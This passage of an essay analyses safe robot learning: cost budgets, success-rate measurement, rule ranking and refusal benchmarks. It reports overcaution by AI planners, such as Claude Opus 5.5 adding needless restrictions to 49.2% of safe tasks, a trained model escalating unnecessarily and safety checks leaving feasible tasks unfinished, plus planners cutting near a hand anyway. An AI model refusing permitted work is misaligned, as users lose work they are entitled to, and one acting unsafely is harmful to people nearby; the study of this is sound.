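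On the fetching task, it is unclear whether the policy even met its budget. A fifth of the baseline's test cost is about 8.7, and Zhang and colleagues report the policy's cost as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another.

Object finding was also tested with budgets of 10% and 50% of the baseline's cost. Stricter budgets led to lower costs, but the test gives only three points on or below the best possible trade-off curve, all from one method on one task.

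In the tests with unattainable goals, none of the baseline's collisions helped it succeed. Its cost was 71.68, compared with 2.20 for the budget-trained policy, so at least 69 units were avoidable. Even 2.20 was probably higher than necessary, since a robot that stopped at once would presumably have collided with almost nothing.

Where success is possible, it is harder to judge the remaining cost. Zhang and colleagues broke it down by type of violation for object finding:

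| Type of violation | Baseline | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck or colliding in tight corners | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Hitting something seen earlier but now out of view | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Touching dangerous equipment | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Damaging fragile objects nearby | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Knocking down precariously placed objects | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Blind-spot collisions make up about 60% of what remains. In each, the robot had recently seen the object it hit, so a policy with memory could have used that information. Better memory or a wider camera view would probably remove many of these collisions, although in some homes the only route may be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate the least achievable cost or the cost of success for any task, so there is no firm lower limit to compare with the 1.9.

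In the data on individual episodes, the baseline's successful episodes tended to have lower cost than its failed ones, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. If success required more collisions, successful episodes should have had higher cost, as they do in the cramped kitchens. A robot that gets lost or stuck tends both to collide and to fail. Part of the correlation may come from difficult homes, where every robot collides and fails more often, so only a comparison within each home would show whether success requires more collisions.

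For the budget-trained policy, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.014). Zhang and colleagues had set their significance threshold at 0.01, so they treated this as no correlation and concluded that safety was largely independent of success. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the correlation would have been significant.

### Success rates of 86.5% and 59%

Tayal and Nambi tested SafeVLA on the navigation task in the same set of simulated homes and reported a success rate of 59%, compared with the 86.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Most of the difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues counted every episode in which the robot found the object as a success, while Tayal and Nambi counted only those that it also completed safely.

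The average costs are close, at 1.85 and 1.82 per episode. If 59% of episodes had no cost, the other 41% must have averaged about 4.4 each. So the policy can stay within an average budget of 2.3 and still break a rule in a large minority of episodes.

The 27.5-point difference between the two figures can't be read as the share of episodes that were unsafe successes, because the two teams ran separate tests. With 200 episodes, a rate of 59% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the scenes and the trained copy of the policy may also have differed. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* reports 85.0% success at a cost of 1.12 for a budget-trained policy on the same task, counting success without the safety condition, which suggests that the definition of success explains much of the gap.

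The two rates also have different upper limits, because the best success rate under an average budget can be much higher than the largest share of episodes that any policy can complete without a violation. If only 65% of homes had a violation-free route, a robot with 59% safe success would be close to the best possible. Neither team reports what share of Safety-CHORES episodes can be completed without a violation.

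Tayal and Nambi's own method reached 68%. If both methods were tested on the same scenes, at least 9 points of SafeVLA's shortfall were avoidable, although a gap of that size between two tests of 200 episodes could be partly due to chance.

### Unsafe successes in manipulation

In tabletop and kitchen manipulation, researchers often take policies that already succeed and count how many of the successes break a safety rule, as Fan and colleagues did in SafeVLA-Bench.

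These counts alone can't distinguish careless policies from tasks that require contact, but the results for each task partly can. On 32 of the 58 tasks, at least one policy had no unsafe successes, so violation-free solutions exist at least in the scenes where that policy succeeded, and other policies' unsafe successes in those scenes were avoidable. For the other 26 tasks, nobody has established whether every scene has a violation-free solution.

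A low rate of safe success, the main measure in SafeStage, has the same ambiguity. In Luo and colleagues' example of the bottle on the coffee can, a robot can move the can safely if it can lift the bottle off first. If the time limit allows only one grasp, there may be no safe way to move the can. A low rate would reflect poor performance in the first case, but in the second the task might be impossible.

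Benchmark designers could settle whether the task in each scene can be completed safely by publishing one demonstration that passes the safety checker, and marking the scene as unresolved if they have none.

### What a paper would have to report

To make the split possible, researchers need to publish not only the two success rates but also the cost each policy actually reached, the number of training steps, the episode length and the rule for counting repeated violations. One missing detail of this kind left the comparison between SPOWL and Wagner and colleagues' method unsettled.

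Results at several budgets are more useful than one result at the conventional budget of 25. For PointGoal1, Spoor and colleagues recommend 15, where the measured trade-off curve is steep, and 40, where it is flatter. Each extra budget gives another lower limit on the best possible curve.

Researchers also need an estimate of the best possible success rate that doesn't come from the policy under test. A planner that knows the whole scene can provide a lower bound, and a proof that no safe route exists can provide an upper bound. These bounds can be useful even when they are far apart.

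Suppose the kitchen engineers, who reported a drop in success from 95% to 62%, also report that a planner found a zero-cost route in 70 of the 100 kitchens. In the other 30 it found a route with a cost of 5, and for 15 of those 30 a proof rules out any lower-cost route. Within a budget of 0.5, the robot can succeed in all 70 kitchens with a zero-cost route and in at least 10 of the others, so S*(0.5) is at least 80%. It can succeed in at most 10 of the 15 kitchens covered by the proof, so S*(0.5) is at most 95%. The budget therefore forces between 0 and 15 points of the 33-point drop, and the other 18 to 33 points are avoidable.

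## What a robot can do when the conflict is real

In the 15 kitchens where a proof rules out any less damaging route to the cup, no training method will teach the robot to fetch it without knocking plates. The engineers can accept more damage, decide which rule the robot should break, let it refuse the job, or change the job to remove the conflict.

### Loosening the budget at a price

Ding and colleagues, who proved that the curve of best reward against budget is concave, also use that curve to choose the budget. Their method, resilient constrained reinforcement learning, starts from a nominal budget that may be impossible to meet and lets training loosen it by an amount x. The engineers set a price for loosening, h(x), in the same units as the reward. The price has to be convex, so each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Training then looks for the policy and the x that

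maximise: E[total reward] − h(x)

subject to: E[total cost] ≤ nominal budget + x

As x grows, each extra unit of budget adds less reward and a larger penalty. The best x is where the reward curve and the penalty h(x) have equal slopes. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium and prove that one exists under mild conditions. For the hundred kitchens, with a nominal budget of 0.5 and h(x) = x²/2, the reward slope is 0.2 and the penalty slope is x, so the best x is 0.2. The budget becomes 0.7, and the best success rate rises from 90% to 94%.

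The method also works when the nominal budget is impossible to meet. On the rubble, where the walking robot falls in at least 30% of episodes, a budget of 0.1 made λ rise without end. Suppose instead that loosening the budget by x carries a penalty of 5x². At equilibrium, λ equals the slope of that penalty, 10x. The robot needs an x of at least 0.2, so λ settles at 2 or somewhat higher. At 2, the task reward keeps a third of the weight in the combined score. Unlike a budget that engineers loosen only for part of training, this one stays loose in the finished policy.

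The engineers still control how unsafe the robot will be, because they choose the penalty h(x) for loosening the budget by x, and training works out the resulting budget. They can also see the final budget, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian run may end above its limit. But the result depends heavily on the penalty. With h(x) = x²/20, the budget rises to 1 and the robot knocks plates in every cramped kitchen. Few engineers could say beforehand how many delivered cups justify a knocked plate, so they would have to try several penalties and look at the resulting budgets. For limits that protect people, such as the factory limits on contact force, they can leave x out and keep the limit fixed.

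### Breaking the least important rule

A single cost adds up different kinds of harm. Vehicle engineers often keep the rules separate and rank them. Planners usually search for a plan that obeys every rule and report failure if they find none. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) sets a different goal, which is to keep the most important rules even if the vehicle has to break lesser ones for a while. (LTL, linear temporal logic, is a formal language for rules about what may happen when.)

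*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applies the idea to a vehicle that has to reach a goal. The planner samples possible movements and checks them against the rules. If every route to the goal breaks a rule, it chooses which rules to break so that the violation is as small as it can make it. The researchers tested it on a self-driving golf cart with a stalled vehicle blocking its lane. The road curved to the right, and without road rules the best route would have cut through the oncoming lane, but the cart overtook the vehicle and then returned to its own lane.

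Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a general version that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives a number for how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. To see how this works, suppose a car is stuck behind a stalled van and has three plans:

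| Plan | Shortfall in clearance from the van | Distance in the oncoming lane | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 m | yes |
| Overtake | 0 m | 30 m | yes |
| Wait | 0 m | 0 m | no |

The car waits if clearance ranks first, staying in lane second and arriving third, but it overtakes if arriving ranks above staying in lane. The task's rank therefore decides whether the car gives up the task or a rule. The golf cart's planner treats reaching the goal as compulsory, so in a conflict it always gives up a rule.

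Strict ranking also differs from weighting with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which would let the car accept a small shortfall in clearance to avoid a long enough stretch in the oncoming lane. Under a strict ranking, the car would drive 300 metres on the wrong side to avoid passing the van one centimetre too close. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts rules into levels and also gives each rule a weight, so engineers can trade off some rules while ranking others strictly.

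Somebody has to rank the rules, and people will disagree about the ranking. A rulebook allows some disagreement because it can leave two rules unranked. When outcomes trade one of those rules against the other, the planner may choose either outcome. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its priorities, so engineers could add local rules without changing the existing priorities. An ordinary cost function contains the same kind of judgement in a less visible form. For example, somebody who assigns a cost of 1 to both a bumped shelf and a knocked plate has decided that they matter equally.

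### Refusing without becoming useless

Sometimes the robot should not do the task at all. In *LEASH* (November 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues test whether robots controlled by general AI models recognise such cases. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. They label each run as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. Harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. When the task is harmful, such as putting a phone into water, a timely refusal counts as a safe success.

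They also built LEASH, a set of three checks around the robot's planner. A separate, fast model scores the instruction before the robot starts, then each action before it runs, and then each opening of the gripper or pouring movement. If the score is too low, the software blocks that step. Only the check on the instruction can end the task. After any other block, the planner has to propose something else, such as a detour around a laptop, or stop. In simulation, the checks changed the results as follows:

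| Planner | Harm, without → with LEASH | Safe success | Safe but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 9.8% → 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 9.4% → 19.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 15.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | 15.6% → 36.2% |

For GPT-6 Astra, harm fell by 11.2 percentage points but safe success rose by only 1.8 points, so most of the reduction in harm came from runs that ended unfinished. These unfinished runs were avoidable, because every RoboRisk task has an outcome that counts as a safe success.

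None of the four planners with LEASH did harm in its 13 runs on the physical arm, but with so few runs the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Each planner safely succeeded in 11 runs and did not complete the other two tasks, which were to move a cleaver around a hand and to pass a small knife to a person. In many of these runs the planner never began the required movement. In others it lifted the arm and declined, or moved the knife away without handing it over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation.

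Cui, Zhao and colleagues, in *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), distinguish more kinds of response. They showed AI models 1,632 situations, taken from generated videos, and asked for one of six decisions. The cup robot could need any of them:

| Decision | When it is right | Example for the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | The shelf is empty apart from the cup |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | The user wants the cup thrown at somebody |
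| Clarify | Information is missing | There are two blue cups |
| Constrain | The task is safe with precautions | The cup is full of hot tea |
| Recover | Something failed and the robot can fix it | The cup slipped and lies on its side |
| Escalate | Only a person can make things safe | Broken glass covers the floor |

An answer counted only if the decision, the explanation of the risk and the proposed next step were all right. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score of the existing models, 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never approved a harmful goal, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the single-image tasks where it should have proceeded. Cui and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 examples, which raised its score by more than 14 points on both kinds of test. But the trained model called for a person in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could fix a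 failure alone, up from 7.1% before training. All these answers were written decisions that no robot carried out.

Other planners have the opposite fault of going ahead when they should hold back. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026), gave AI planners 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, because they were ambiguous, impossible or contradictory. One was to put a keyboard inside a cup. The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them, and a Google model built for robots did so on 16.5%. Adding an explicit policy and examples to the prompt raised the robot model's rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000. But a planner should hold back on every instruction in the set, so one that refused everything would score 100%.

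In tests that include feasible tasks, instructions that stress avoiding risk can lower or raise the rate of safe success, depending on the model. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for four tasks in this way. Safe success for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 59% to 21%, while runs that were safe but incomplete rose from 7% to 52%. For a smaller model, Qwen 7B, the same change raised safe success from 19% to 47%.

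Some robots cannot hold back when they should, because their training never taught them to keep still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues gave impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", to two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA policy from NVIDIA. In 200 simulated episodes with each version, the robot never held still. It completed a task nobody had asked for in 61% of episodes with one version and 73% with the other. These instructions were impossible rather than dangerous, but a robot that cannot decline them cannot decline dangerous ones either.

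Jang and colleagues point out that VLA training pairs every instruction with a recorded movement, and that some engineers delete the moments when the robot stands still. They tried three ways to make policies hold still. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies they tested. A check that compares the policy's first planned movements with those for an empty instruction kept five of the six still when the instruction was meaningless. Further training on examples of holding still almost eliminated contact after meaningless instructions. But when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, these further-trained policies moved every time and completed some task in 66 to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognize meaningless instructions, but not to tell whether a task is possible. Home robots trained under a cost budget mostly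 stopped when their goals were unattainable, though they had no way to tell anyone why.

People may trust a robot more when it refuses a risky request and offers an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, to rate a robot's answers to clearly risky requests, such as lifting a crate above its rated load. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. None of the requests was safe, so the ratings do not show how people react to needless refusals, which can be a problem for budget-trained policies. In the same researchers' simulation, a Lagrangian policy refused 16.9 times per episode and an ordinary one 14.2 times, but they obeyed unsafe requests at nearly the same rate.

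### When stopping does harm

In one RoboRisk task, the robot moves a heated pan onto a wooden board, and then the user asks it to put the pan in their hands. While the pan is on the board, the robot can refuse without risk. Suppose instead that the robot recognises the danger when it is already holding the pan over the user's hands. If it freezes, the hot pan stays there, and if it opens the gripper, the pan falls.

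Suppose the user gets burned in 10% of cases if the arm freezes, 90% if it lets go and 1% if it carries the pan back to the board. The least achievable cost from this state is 0.01 burns, so the robot cannot meet a rule that allows no risk of a burn. It should still carry the pan back. A check with a fixed threshold, like the ones in LEASH, could reject that movement because it involves some risk. The arm would then stay frozen, at ten times the risk, until the planner proposed an action that passed. To prevent this, engineers would have to score standing still like any other action and allow the least harmful one.

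The robot could also prevent the situation by checking, before it lifts the pan, that it will have somewhere to put the pan down from every point on its path. Calling a person is not enough on its own, because the robot has to hold the pan somewhere until help arrives.

### Changing the problem

Unlike these responses, changing the conditions of the task can lower the cost of success. The robot could move the plate rack before it reaches for the cup, and engineers could give it more time or a different tool. A different tool may even let the robot follow some instructions that look contradictory. Yeke and colleagues classify "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" as impossible, but a robot with tongs might be able to do it if using tongs doesn't count as touching.

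A robot can also ask a person to remove the hazard. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, GPT-4o had to cut fruit near a human hand and could ask for simulated help. It recognised the danger in all 100 episodes and asked for help in 88, of which 80 ended in safe success. In the other 12 it cut the fruit anyway, and all ended unsafely. On the two hazardous tasks that involved people, no model finished safely when help was unavailable, while GPT-4o had a safe success rate of 88% when help was available.

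That does not prove the tasks were impossible without help. GPT-4o mini reached 44% on the same two tasks when it could ask for help, although it hardly ever did. Simply having the option in its list of actions seems to have changed its plans.

Asking for help also takes up somebody's time. GPT-4o made 168 calls for help to achieve its 80 safe successes, and nearly half of the calls were repeats. Many of the repeats came in episodes where the robot also failed to plan its own movements, which a person can't fix by moving the hazard. In an episode of another task, GPT-4o called seven times and still failed.

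Clearing the obstacle adds steps that can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies on 100 demonstrations for each task. The policies watered a plant safely 50 to 59 percentage points less often when they first had to move a power strip. In 52 of 100 episodes with one set-up, GPT-4o mini planned to put the strip somewhere safe without first picking it up, and in 32 of those it watered the plant anyway. A safe sequence exists, so this loss is avoidable, but engineers who add a new option should expect to need more training before it helps.

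### What an average budget can express

A constrained Markov decision process with a budget on average cost can represent some of these responses directly, and others only after engineers change the model:

| Response | How it fits an average budget |
|---|---|
| Loosen the budget | As a larger b, with the price subtracted from the reward |
| Break the least important rule | As a series of problems, one per rank |
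| Refuse or ask | Only if refusing and asking are actions with their own rewards |
| Change the problem | Only if the robot can make the change itself |

When rules are ranked, engineers first find the lowest achievable cost for the most important rule and set that cost as its budget. They then minimise the cost of the next rule within that budget, and repeat this down the ranking. The ranking holds only on average, not in every episode.

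An ordinary budget treats a refusal the same as a silent failure. A kitchen robot that explains that it can't reach the cup safely earns no reward and incurs no cost, just like one that stands still. Suppose engineers add a "decline" action that ends the episode and earns 0.3. In a cramped kitchen, the route past the plates scores 1 − 5λ, so the robot declines whenever λ is above 0.14 and never has a reason to stand still silently. But if the reward for declining is too high, a robot that succeeds in only a quarter of its attempts would decline in open kitchens too, because declining would earn more than trying.

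The difference matters most when people repeat a failed request. With a budget of 0.5, the robot can take the route past the plates in half of its visits to cramped kitchens and fail in the rest. Suppose each of the 100 households wants one cup and repeats the request until it arrives. The 80 open kitchens need one episode each and the 20 cramped ones need two on average, for a total of 120 episodes. Each cramped kitchen gets one successful trip at a cost of 5, for a total cost of 100. The average cost is then 0.83 per episode, well above the budget, even though the robot's policy hasn't changed.

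If the robot instead always serves ten of the cramped kitchens and openly declines in the other ten, asking again changes nothing, and extra requests in the kitchens where it declines only lower the average. The households it turns down learn straight away that they have to fetch the cup themselves, move the rack, or tell the robot they don't mind a few knocked plates.
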